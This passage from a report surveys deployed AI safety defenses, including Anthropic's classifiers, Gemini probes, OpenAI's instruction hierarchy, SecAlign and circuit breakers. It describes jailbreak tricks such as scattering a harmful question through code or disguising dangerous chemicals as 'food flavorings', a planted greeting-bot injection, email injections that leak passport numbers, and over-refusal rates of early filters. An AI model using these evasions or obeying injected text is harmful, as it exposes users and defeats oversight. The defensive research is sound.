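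Neither figure measures how many products use the model. A company might download a guard model once and run it on millions of requests a day, while a researcher's test script might download it again every time it starts. Some users never download the model because a hosting company such as NVIDIA runs it for them. Others download it only to score answers in an experiment.

Integrations are also weak evidence that people use a model. Mozilla.ai and NVIDIA have made Llama Guard easier to use, but a library can support a model that few of its users choose.

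### OneShield on the InstructLab repository

IBM's OneShield is a small deployment with unusually good documentation. It runs several detectors in parallel on the same text to look for content such as self-harm, hateful language and personal information. A separate policy manager receives all the results and decides whether to allow the text, block it or mask part of it. DeLuca and colleagues report that IBM has run OneShield internally since late 2023, typically on thousands of requests a day.

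IBM used OneShield publicly on InstructLab, an open-source project by IBM and Red Hat that lets anyone contribute examples for fine-tuning a language model. OneShield ran as a bot on the project's GitHub repository and checked each proposed contribution for violations of the code of conduct, such as harassment or publishing someone's private address. If it found a possible violation, it left a comment and blocked automatic merging until someone from a team of about ten had reviewed the contribution.

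By the time of the paper, the bot had checked more than 1,200 contributions, and the team had confirmed violations in about 100 of them (8.25 percent). DeLuca and colleagues don't report how many of the bot's warnings the team rejected or how many violations the bot missed.

They do give error rates for the self-harm detector. On its own test set, 96 percent of the texts it flagged concerned self-harm. On text from InstructLab, only 30 to 38 percent did, even though the detector wrongly flagged no more than 0.32 percent of harmless texts. The share was lower because self-harm was rare there, which is the base-rate problem in a real deployment. The detector also caught every true case, but there may have been very few. For one type of text, 37.5 percent of the flagged texts concerned self-harm, which is what three true cases among eight would give.

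Low precision did little harm because a person checked each warning, and contributors, unlike chatbot users, can wait for a review. The detectors could also run without a graphics processor.

IBM had another advantage in its training data. DeLuca and colleagues describe getting good data from real use as the main challenge in building guardrails, and they could draw on more than 156 million records of prompts and responses from IBM's internal use of language models. IBM has released one of the detectors, a small model that detects hateful, abusive and profane language. A university group could copy the design of the other detectors from the paper, but it would not have IBM's records to train them on.

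### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published its method for building Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters for its Claude models, but has not released the filters themselves. It left some details out of the first paper for security reasons, but its papers and announcements document the filters' full development from an unusable prototype to deployment on a major product.

The method starts with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the example given by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids helping someone purify restricted chemicals. The team turns the rules into filters in four steps:

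1. A language model without the usual safety training writes questions for each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Language models translate and paraphrase these examples, disguise them with known jailbreaks and invent new attacks.
3. The team adds ordinary, harmless requests and answers from contractors, so that the filters learn not to block them.
4. The team trains an input classifier and an output classifier on all this material. The output classifier updates its score after every token and can stop an answer partway through.

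Because the examples are synthetic, Anthropic can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating more data, without waiting for real attacks.

Anthropic tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. About 183 people made a serious attempt, and Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours in total. None of them reported a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical to deploy.

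One apparent success in this test came from a fault in the surrounding software. The service could still send up to 128 more tokens to the user after the output classifier flagged an answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this fault.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version. They used smaller models as classifiers, greatly expanded the list of permitted content and reset the thresholds. In automated tests, it reduced the share of successful jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also increased computing costs by 23.7 percent.

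These figures come from a different system from the prototype that people spent 3,000 hours attacking. Sharma and colleagues tested the practical version with automated attacks, and its rules covered only chemical weapons. When they applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74 percent. Quoting the 3,000 hours together with the 0.38 points therefore makes the defense look better than the experiments showed. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that a bug bounty for the first generation had produced one universal jailbreak.

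Anthropic deployed the method four months after the paper. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) states that classifiers based on it protect Claude Opus 4, at first only against biological weapons. Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons, and the company couldn't rule out that Opus 4 could do so. The policy gave Anthropic a reason to accept the extra cost, and limiting the classifiers to one subject kept false positives down.

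Anthropic has other defenses, so the classifiers didn't have to stop every attack. It uses slower, more powerful classifiers to look for jailbreaks after the fact, pays people who report jailbreaks, and retrains its filters on variations of the attacks found in these ways. Vetted customers with legitimate scientific work can get exemptions.

### The cheaper version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways attackers got around the first classifiers. One was to scatter pieces of a harmful question through a block of computer code and ask the model to put them together, which the input classifier missed. The other was to have the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that it looked to the output classifier like an answer about food.

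Such tricks also make the model less capable. One reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions from 74 percent to 49 percent, and another reduced it to 32 percent. Attackers could probably find versions that reduce the model's capability less.

Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. It was harder to fool but required 50 percent more computing than the older pair of classifiers. To save money, the team put a smaller classifier in front of it that checked everything and passed about 10 percent of traffic to the larger one. A false alarm at the first stage only led to a second check, so the team could tolerate many of them.

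In this two-stage system, the small classifier accounted for about 77 percent of the cost because it ran on every exchange. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear activation probe, which works from numbers that Claude has already computed. For each token, the probe calculates

probability of harm = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of the model's activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, the researchers estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter model used as a filter would need about 8 billion.

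Training the probe was difficult because the labels applied to whole exchanges, but the probe has to judge each token as the model writes it. A harmful answer may begin with a harmless paragraph, so the researchers made training concentrate on the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. This way, the probe wasn't penalized for treating the harmless opening as harmless. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't trigger it. The probe worked best with both changes.

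In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The table compares the four systems. A "serious jailbreak" is one that got the model to answer at least six of eight test questions with half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Live requests refused |
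|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in compute overhead, which Anthropic estimates would be about 1 percent for the final system if it ran on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7 percent for the 2025 version.

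The gain in security over the previous design is less certain. If the final system were as easy to break as the two-stage system without a probe, testers would still find at most one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts about half the time. At the oldest system's rate, they would do so about 12 percent of the time. Both figures treat the attempts as independent. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. The paid testers didn't find one for the two-stage system without a probe either, but experts outside the bounty program later did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

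Anthropic says the refusal rate fell by 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, comparing the final system with the one in the 2025 paper. In the newer paper's own comparison, the older pair refused 0.073 percent of requests, and the system without a probe refused 0.036 percent, fewer than the final system. The abstract for *Constitutional Classifiers++* on ICLR's website presents the system without a probe as the production version, so readers may see either 0.036 or 0.05 percent given as the production refusal rate.

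The probe also helps answer a question left open by Alotaibi and Ahmed's study of layered safeguards: whether two good filters of different kinds catch each other's misses. On about 7,000 stored exchanges from human attackers, the scores of the probe and a separate classifier agreed less than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though the probe added almost no computation. The researchers chose the best weighting for each pair on the same data they used to score it, but equal weighting did nearly as well.

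The final system's refusal rate comes from a month-long "shadow deployment" on requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A filter in shadow deployment normally scores live requests without blocking any. This is far more realistic than a laboratory benchmark, but it doesn't show that the filter protected users during that month.

OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The first classifier checks only whether a conversation concerns a dangerous subject, such as biology. If it does, a second classifier that uses more compute examines the conversation.

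### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

Anthropic's classifiers later helped it sell the kind of model it had previously held back. In April 2026, it gave its first Mythos-class model only to selected organizations because of the model's hacking ability. Less than three months later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). The difference was a new set of safeguards, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes as an extension of its earlier classifiers.

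The classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by collecting its answers. When they flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers it instead and the user gets a notice. False positives do less harm this way because the user still gets a useful answer, so Anthropic can flag a much wider range of requests than it could if it refused them. At launch, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

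The switch to Opus 4.8 happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. This isn't directly comparable to the 0.05 percent of requests that the earlier system flagged, because a session can contain many requests. In a hypothetical case where each session had 20 requests and the classifiers flagged requests at random, 5 percent of sessions would mean about 0.26 percent of requests, or about five times the earlier rate. Anthropic acknowledged making the safeguards stricter than ideal to release the model sooner. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a commentary on the launch in the newsletter Interconnects, says the filters "appear quite sensitive" and that examples were already spreading online.

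Outside testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing, but the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief initial test. Anthropic doesn't expect to prevent universal jailbreaks completely and aims to make them slow and expensive enough to detect before anyone uses them widely. To help detect them, it now keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including business customers' traffic. An outside research group would find it hard to design or test a defense that depends on such records.

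### From a research tool to a probe for Gemini

Activation probes began as a way to study models. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to find out what information a trained model's activations contain. Other researchers later used probes to detect deception and high-stakes conversations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history and describes what Google DeepMind had to change before probes could detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

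The main obstacle was the length of real prompts. A programmer may paste several whole repositories into Gemini, and the researchers tested prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A standard linear probe scores each token and takes the average. A harmful request of 20 tokens would make up only about 0.002 percent of such a prompt, so it would barely change the average.

Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem, but it can flag a long, harmless prompt because one of its hundreds of thousands of tokens scored highly by chance. Google DeepMind therefore averaged the scores within 10-token windows, giving more weight to the tokens that the probe treats as important, and took the highest average. The idea of using the highest-scoring window came from earlier work by McKenzie and colleagues, whose training method closely resembles the one Anthropic used for its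 probe.

| How the probe combines token scores | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average | 87.9% | 0% |
| Highest single scores | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The last row shows that training on long prompts also works, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations didn't fit in the processors' memory. A university group that tested probes only on short prompts would have had no reason to discover the problem.

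When Kramár and colleagues set the blocking threshold, they counted the false positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. They were more tolerant of false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions, which closely resemble real attacks. Their chosen probe still flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary coding prompts in one test. At that rate, a service that receives 10 million such prompts a day would flag about 70,000 of them.

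A probe works better as a first check than as the final one. The researchers used the probe's result in clear cases and sent uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model. By their weighted measure, this combination made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

The chosen probe missed 42 percent of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories and 26 percent of attacks spread over several turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21 percent and 14 percent, respectively. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

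Google uses probes in its products. Its researchers write in a paper that their findings "have informed the successful deployment" of probes in versions of Gemini that serve users. That statement doesn't specify which design Google chose or what happens when a probe flags a request. The paper's seven authors thank 15 other people by name for adding the probes to Gemini. An outside group could publish a better probe design, but using it would still require a team like that and access to the model's activations.

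### Probes for other companies' models

Reflection AI, another model developer, has tried to make that last step easier. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) name three problems that keep companies from adopting probes. Probes are usually less accurate than a language model used as a filter. Developers often train them on one label for a whole conversation, so it is hard to tell whether a probe can distinguish a harmful request from a harmless reply. The software that runs large models also has to pass activations to the probe for every token.

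The team's probe has about 350,000 parameters, but it keeps a running memory of the conversation. The researchers trained it on more than a million labeled passages from agents' work to teach it where in a conversation the harm occurred. At a threshold meant to flag at most 5 percent of harmless test conversations, it caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages, while a large language model reading the text caught 72.7 percent. The harmless conversations were deliberately hard to tell from harmful ones, so the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic should be lower, but 5 percent would be far too high for most services.

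Alfano and colleagues also built the probe into vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. With 64 simultaneous users and an extra graphics processor for the probe, SGLang produced 0.6 percent less text. This makes probes more practical for companies that run their own models, though it doesn't show that any of them uses one.

When the researchers replayed attacks on their company's Beam model, the probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27 to 0.56 percent. This may overstate the protection, because the attackers had adapted those attacks to Beam, not to the probe, and because the calculation counts an attack as blocked even if the probe flags it only at the end of the response. By then, a service that shows text as the model writes it might already have delivered the harmful part.

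## Training methods that reached deployment, and some that did not

Unlike filters and probes, training methods change the model itself. They usually add nothing to the cost of each answer because there is no second model to run. However, a company that rents its model from a provider can't apply them.

### OpenAI's instruction hierarchy

A language model receives the developer's system prompt, the user's request and any web pages it retrieves as one long text. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argue that prompt injection and related attacks work because models tend to give all of this text the same authority. They compare such a model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges.

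The OpenAI team trained a model to rank instructions by their source. The system prompt ranks highest, then the user, then material from tools and websites. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction unless it conflicts with a higher-ranked one, in which case it should ignore the lower-ranked instruction, or refuse if it can't otherwise proceed.

The training examples cover both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, the team split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts and placed them at different ranks. The model learned to write the poem it would have written if the whole request had been in the system prompt. For conflicting instructions, it learned to answer as if the lower-ranked instruction weren't there. In one example, the system prompt contains an instruction to list the main verbs in a text, and the text contains an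 order to become a greeting bot and output "Howdy, partner!" The correct answer is "are, output", which are verbs from the planted order.

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo this way and compared it with a copy trained without the hierarchy examples. Resistance to attacks improved by up to 63 percent, and by up to 34 percent on attacks deliberately left out of training, including jailbreaks. Scores on ordinary ability tests stayed about the same, but the model refused more harmless questions about its system prompt and more harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. Describing the hierarchy in the system prompt without the training worked much less well. The team expected that powerful attacks would still succeed.

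OpenAI's instruction hierarchy paper announces no code or weights, but the method spread. OpenAI said in July 2024 that GPT-4o mini was its first model to use the method. In its August 2025 risk management framework, xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, says it trains its models to recognize and obey an instruction hierarchy, and cites OpenAI's paper. xAI presents this as a way to keep models controllable rather than as a defense against prompt injection, and doesn't explain how closely its training follows OpenAI's. Still, this is a rare public case of one company using another's published defense, and xAI evidently worked from the published description.

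*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the method, uses five ranks, and comes with public code. A university group posted StruQ, a training-based response to prompt injection, two months before OpenAI's hierarchy appeared, though the paper calls OpenAI's the first.

### What Google tested for Gemini and what it kept

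Companies seldom publish tests of defenses they then decide not to rely on, but *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests from Google DeepMind. In the main scenario, a user asks Gemini for help with email, and one message contains a hidden instruction to send the user's private information, such as a passport number, to an attacker. The attack counts as successful only if Gemini issues a working command that includes that information. Automated methods could write a highly effective injection against an undefended version of Gemini 2.0 for less than $10.

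The team first tried eight defenses that don't change the model. Seven came from published work or built on it.

| Defense | What it does |
|---|---|
| In-context learning | Adds a description and examples of attacks to the prompt |
| Spotlighting | Puts markers throughout untrusted text and tells the model not to trust it |
| Paraphrasing | Has another model reword the untrusted text |
| Warning | Tells the model, after the untrusted text, not to reveal private information |
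| Perplexity filter | Flags text that a language model finds improbable |
| Self-reflection | Asks the same model whether an attack has succeeded |
| Retrieved data classifier | Compares the response with the untrusted text |
| User instruction classifier | Compares the response with the user's request, without the untrusted text |

Most of the defenses did poorly even against injections written for the undefended model. The perplexity filter wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless text, and the best attack still succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. The team then adapted three attack methods to each defense. In 16 of the 24 combinations, the adapted attack did at least as well as the original. It did worse in the other eight, probably because the defense disrupted the automated search rather than because it was robust.

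The warning was the exception. In a test where the attacker tried to get the passport number into a calendar event, it cut the success rate of one of the strongest adaptive attacks from 100 percent to 10.8 percent. But a real assistant can't always refuse to share private information, because users sometimes want it to, for instance when booking a flight. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the warning would work less well against more complex attacks than in their simple test, where the attacker needs just one extra action.

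Google's lasting choice was adversarial training, which it used to develop Gemini 2.5:

1. The team generated varied conversations in which an agent uses tools and has access to invented private data.
2. Automated attacks produced thousands of injections that worked on these conversations.
3. The team gave the model the warning and collected answers that resisted the injections. The user instruction classifier helped remove any answer that still obeyed the attacker.
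4. Google fine-tuned the model on the attacked conversations paired with the good answers, and added further adversarial training through reinforcement learning, which rewards good behavior.

The warning therefore influenced Gemini without having to appear in every prompt. A list of the safeguards running in the product would not include this kind of adoption.

The table gives the success rates of attacks adapted to each of the two models, which had no external defenses. TAP and actor-critic write injections in ordinary language, while beam search uses strings of odd tokens.

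| Attack | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89 to 42 percent, but the improvement was very uneven. Google had left the calendar tool out of training to test whether the defense carried over to new tools, and TAP still succeeded on that tool almost every time. Testing only with a fixed set of older injections would have missed this weakness, because injections written for Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92 percent of the time on that model but only 18 percent on Gemini 2.5.

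According to Shi and colleagues, Google included their data in Gemini's training because it made the model harder to attack without noticeably reducing its performance on other tasks. TAP still succeeded against the trained model 94.6 percent of the time in the calendar test, but adding the warning cut that to 6.2 percent. Most of that protection probably came from the warning, which had done nearly as well on Gemini 2.0 without the added training.

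### From StruQ to weights released with Meta

StruQ, a method from the University of California, Berkeley, appeared two months before OpenAI's instruction hierarchy. It puts trusted instructions and untrusted data in separate parts of the input and trains the model to ignore any instructions in the data. OpenAI's model, by contrast, may follow a user's instruction if it fits the system prompt.

*SecAlign* (2024) added preference training, which shows the model a good and a bad answer to the same input. In one example from the follow-up paper, the trusted instruction is to provide a recipe for a given dish. The untrusted data should contain only the dish's name, but it reads "Omelette. What are the origins of yoga?" The preferred answer is an omelette recipe, and the rejected answer is about the history of yoga. Neither answer is harmful, so the model learns whose instructions to follow rather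 than which subjects to avoid.

The training minimizes this loss, known as direct preference optimization:

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(g|x) / π₀(g|x)) − log(π(b|x) / π₀(b|x))])

Here x is the input with the injection, g is the good answer and b is the bad one. π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the same probability for the original model. β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in these probabilities, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start, the two models are identical, so the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the recipe and halves that of the yoga answer, the loss falls to about 0.22 when β is 1.

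*SecAlign* reached Meta from Berkeley through a joint program that supported it, the Meta-BAIR Commons, and through Meta researchers who worked on it. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, then applied the method to larger models and found a serious loss of usefulness, where the original paper had reported a negligible one. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, completed 59.8 percent of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks before SecAlign was applied and 6.2 percent after.

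One cause was that SecAlign always put the injected instructions at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent with a long system prompt, the last instruction is often the user's real request. A model with this fault produced no output when asked to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment.

Chen and colleagues fixed this by placing about half the injections at the beginning. They also had the undefended model write the training answers, replacing those from an outdated OpenAI model with a different style.

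| Measure on Llama 3.3 70B | No defense | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed, AgentDojo | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Ordinary web tasks completed, WASP | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| Attack success, AgentDojo | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Attack success, InjecAgent | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Adaptive attack success, AlpacaFarm | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign's perfect score against attacks on AgentDojo is less impressive than it looks, because the model does almost nothing and is therefore hard to hijack. Meta-SecAlign's gain in ordinary tasks is unusual, since the same training reduced AgentDojo performance on three other models by 1.0 to 2.1 percentage points. The main weakness, shown in the last row, is that an attacker who can study the model's weights still succeeds nearly half the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search-based attacks by Nasr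 and colleagues also beat their model, and write that prompt injection "is not solved".

With Meta's help, Chen and colleagues released their code and the weights of two defended models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, under licenses that allow commercial use. But they report no use in a Meta product, so the public evidence does not show that Meta deployed them.

The method could probably compete with what companies use. On SEP, a test that plants unrelated instructions in ordinary text, injections succeeded 4 percent of the time against the 70-billion-parameter model and 53 percent of the time against GPT-5. On AgentDojo, GPT-5 did better, with injections succeeding 0.2 percent of the time, compared with 1.9 percent for the 70-billion-parameter model. These comparisons are rough, since GPT-5 may have had other defenses around it.

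Chawin Sitawarin, one of StruQ's four creators, later helped write Google's report on Gemini. The report cites StruQ and SecAlign, but neither is among the defenses Google tested for it. Like SecAlign, Google's training teaches a model to answer as it would have without the injection, but this similarity doesn't show that Google took the idea from Berkeley.

### Deliberative alignment and circuit breakers

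Two methods for training models to refuse harmful requests appeared within seven months of each other in 2024 but had different outcomes. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December. It teaches a model the text of OpenAI's safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. First, a model with the rules in its prompt writes out its reasoning and an answer to each training request. The team discards poor examples, removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that follow the rules.

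OpenAI announced that it had used deliberative alignment on its o-series reasoning models, which is direct evidence of deployment. These models already reasoned before answering, so the method suited a product OpenAI was building anyway. Other researchers have started to study its limits. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behavior to the base model, meaning the model before safety training.

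Circuit breakers act on a model's activations instead of its reasoning. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), Zou, Phan and colleagues argue that developers can't anticipate every jailbreak, but that harmful answers involve similar patterns inside the model, whatever prompt produced them. Their method trains the model so that these patterns no longer lead to a usable answer.

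The training uses two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, and the other contains ordinary conversations and appropriate refusals. For each text, the researchers compare the activations of the original model, h₀, with those of the model in training, h:

loss on harmful text = max(0, cos(h₀, h))

loss on ordinary text = ‖h₀ − h‖

The cosine is 1 if the two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The loss on harmful text therefore pushes the activations away from the pattern that used to produce harm, while the loss on ordinary text keeps the other activations where they were. Training begins with all the weight on the loss for harmful text and ends with equal weight on both losses. Models with good safety training seldom produce harmful answers to learn from, so the researchers removed the harmful requests from some examples and kept only the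 answers.

The method cut the average attack success rate from 38.1 to 3.8 percent on Llama-3-8B and from 76.7 to 9.8 percent on Mistral-7B, reductions of 90 and 87 percent. Scores on general ability tests barely changed. Xu and colleagues later measured average reductions of 77 and 71 percent on models of the same two families with a different set of attacks, so the method still worked fairly well, though less well than in the original paper.

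The strongest claims made for circuit breakers did not hold up. Zou and colleagues had reported that attacks altering the numbers that represent a prompt, rather than its words, succeeded only 9.6 percent of the time on Llama. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, modified such attacks and reached 100 percent. The attack requires access to the model's weights, so someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can carry it out, but an ordinary customer of an online service can't.

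### Whether any large developer uses circuit breakers

There is no clear public evidence that a large developer has put circuit breakers into a product. xAI came closest when its February 2025 draft risk management framework (xAI, 2025) listed circuit breakers, citing the paper, among safeguards that it "may potentially utilize". The August version, which cites OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, lists safety training, system prompts and filters, but not circuit breakers. The June 2026 framework (xAI, 2026) does not list them either.

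xAI doesn't explain the change. It may have tested circuit breakers and rejected them, or never tried them, or decided to publish a less specific list. The documents show only that a large developer considered circuit breakers publicly and then stopped mentioning them.

The creators of circuit breakers tried to commercialize the method. They released their code and the trained weights of two models, and several of them founded a company, Gray Swan. Gray Swan's *Systems online* (2024) announced Cygnet, a hardened version of Llama 3 that combined circuit breakers with other ways of controlling activations. Anyone could try Cygnet free on a website or pay to use it in software. In the original circuit breakers paper, attacks on Cygnet succeeded 0.8 percent of the time on average, and it scored higher than ordinary Llama on general ability tests.

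Gray Swan now emphasizes other products. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) describes a platform that doesn't include Cygnet. Its three parts are a monitor that blocks dangerous behavior while a customer's model is running, an automated testing tool and a community of human attackers. The monitor can enforce each customer's own rules, while customers had to switch to a small model that Gray Swan had chosen to use Cygnet. This difference may explain the change, though the company gives no reason.

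According to Link, 11 recent system cards, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, cite Gray Swan as an evaluator. This is evidence that leading developers use the company's tests, but not that they use circuit breakers. Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter is also on OpenAI's board, according to the host of *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*, but that doesn't show that OpenAI uses circuit breakers.

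### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models

Anyone can remove an open-weight model's refusals by fine-tuning it, so researchers have also tried to protect models by filtering dangerous material out of the training data or by modifying the model after training.

Some defenses modify a finished model. Unlearning tries to erase some of the model's knowledge. One unlearning method, RMU, pushes the model's activations on dangerous subjects in a random direction, and the circuit breakers method was developed from it. Tamper-resistant fine-tuning simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the parameters so that the attack does less damage. Unlearning and tamper-resistant fine-tuning both cost much less than training a new model, and a university group can apply them to a model it has downloaded.

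Defenses applied during safety training have done badly in independent tests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and Tseng, 2026) compared 21 open-weight models, some with added defenses, under nine kinds of tampering. It tried many settings for each attack on each model, as a determined attacker would, and found that current versions of these defenses largely failed.

Filtering training data looks sturdier, at least for biology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data without material relevant to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material, over ten times as much as methods applied to finished models had withstood, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering can't stop a model from using dangerous information in its prompt or search results, so an agent with web access would need other safeguards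 too.

Filtering must happen before or during training, so nobody can add it to an existing model. Few academic groups can afford to train a large model from scratch. The researchers could demonstrate the method on small models of their own, but a company has to apply it to a large one.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with that material and 33.3 percent for the previous model, Kimi K3.

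The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). One likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to improve. Knowledge of how to handle a particular virus, by contrast, is easier to separate from the rest of biology. K3.1 Pro also builds on K3, so the cuts probably couldn't remove what K3 had already learned. This makes them a weaker form of filtering than filtering the data for a model trained from scratch.

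Moonshot said it only wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. By its count, a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent. The cuts lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above that figure to below it, which met the aim, but the model remains very good at hacking and an attacker could simply use the higher-scoring DeepSeek model instead.

### How the cases compare

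| Method | Who developed it | Stage of training | Main cost | Public evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | OpenAI | Fine-tuning before release | Some extra refusals | OpenAI and xAI state that they use it |
| Gemini's adversarial training | Google DeepMind | Fine-tuning before release | Generating many attacks | Google states that it used it for Gemini 2.5 |
| Deliberative alignment | OpenAI | Fine-tuning before release | Time spent reasoning about the rules | OpenAI states that it used it for its o-series |
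| Meta-SecAlign | UC Berkeley and Meta | Fine-tuning of finished models | Small loss of usefulness on most tests | Public weights, but no known product |
| Circuit breakers | Gray Swan, Carnegie Mellon and the Center for AI Safety | Fine-tuning of finished models | Very small loss of ability | Part of Cygnet, but no known use by a large developer |
| Data filtering | Several groups, including Moonshot | Before or during the main training | Lost knowledge, and a new training run for full effect | Moonshot states that it used a version for Kimi K3.1 Pro |

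The clearest pattern is that a method was more likely to be deployed when its developer controlled the training run. OpenAI and Google developed methods for models that they were already training, so they could test a method at full size and include it in the next release. SecAlign and circuit breakers were applied to models that others had finished. A defended copy of a finished model comes out later than the original, and users have to choose it over the original or a newer model. There are exceptions to the pattern. Gray Swan had its own model, Cygnet, but still moved on to other products, and xAI adopted a method that it hadn't invented.

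The methods that companies adopted don't consistently need less computing per answer or have stronger published results than the others. Meta-SecAlign and circuit breakers add no computing per answer, while deliberative alignment can add some. Attacks succeeded less often against circuit breakers in their original paper than against Gemini 2.5 in Google's report, though the two teams tested different attacks for different purposes.

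A defense's effect on a model's ordinary usefulness may matter more. SecAlign's first version would have made most agents unusable, and Google kept adversarial training because it didn't noticeably reduce usefulness. But circuit breakers also reduced usefulness only slightly in their creators' tests, so lost usefulness can't be the whole explanation.

Six cases can't establish causes, especially cases chosen because they succeeded or became well known. Suppose a company tries 20 of its own training methods and 20 from universities, and keeps two of each. If it publishes papers about its own two and never mentions the university ones, an outsider will see two successes for company research and none for university research, even though both had the same success rate. The outsider also won't see the 36 methods the company rejected. To test whether control of the training run makes the difference,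 someone would have to choose a set of methods before knowing what became of them, and companies would have to disclose which ones they had tried.

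## How to choose defense research that others can use

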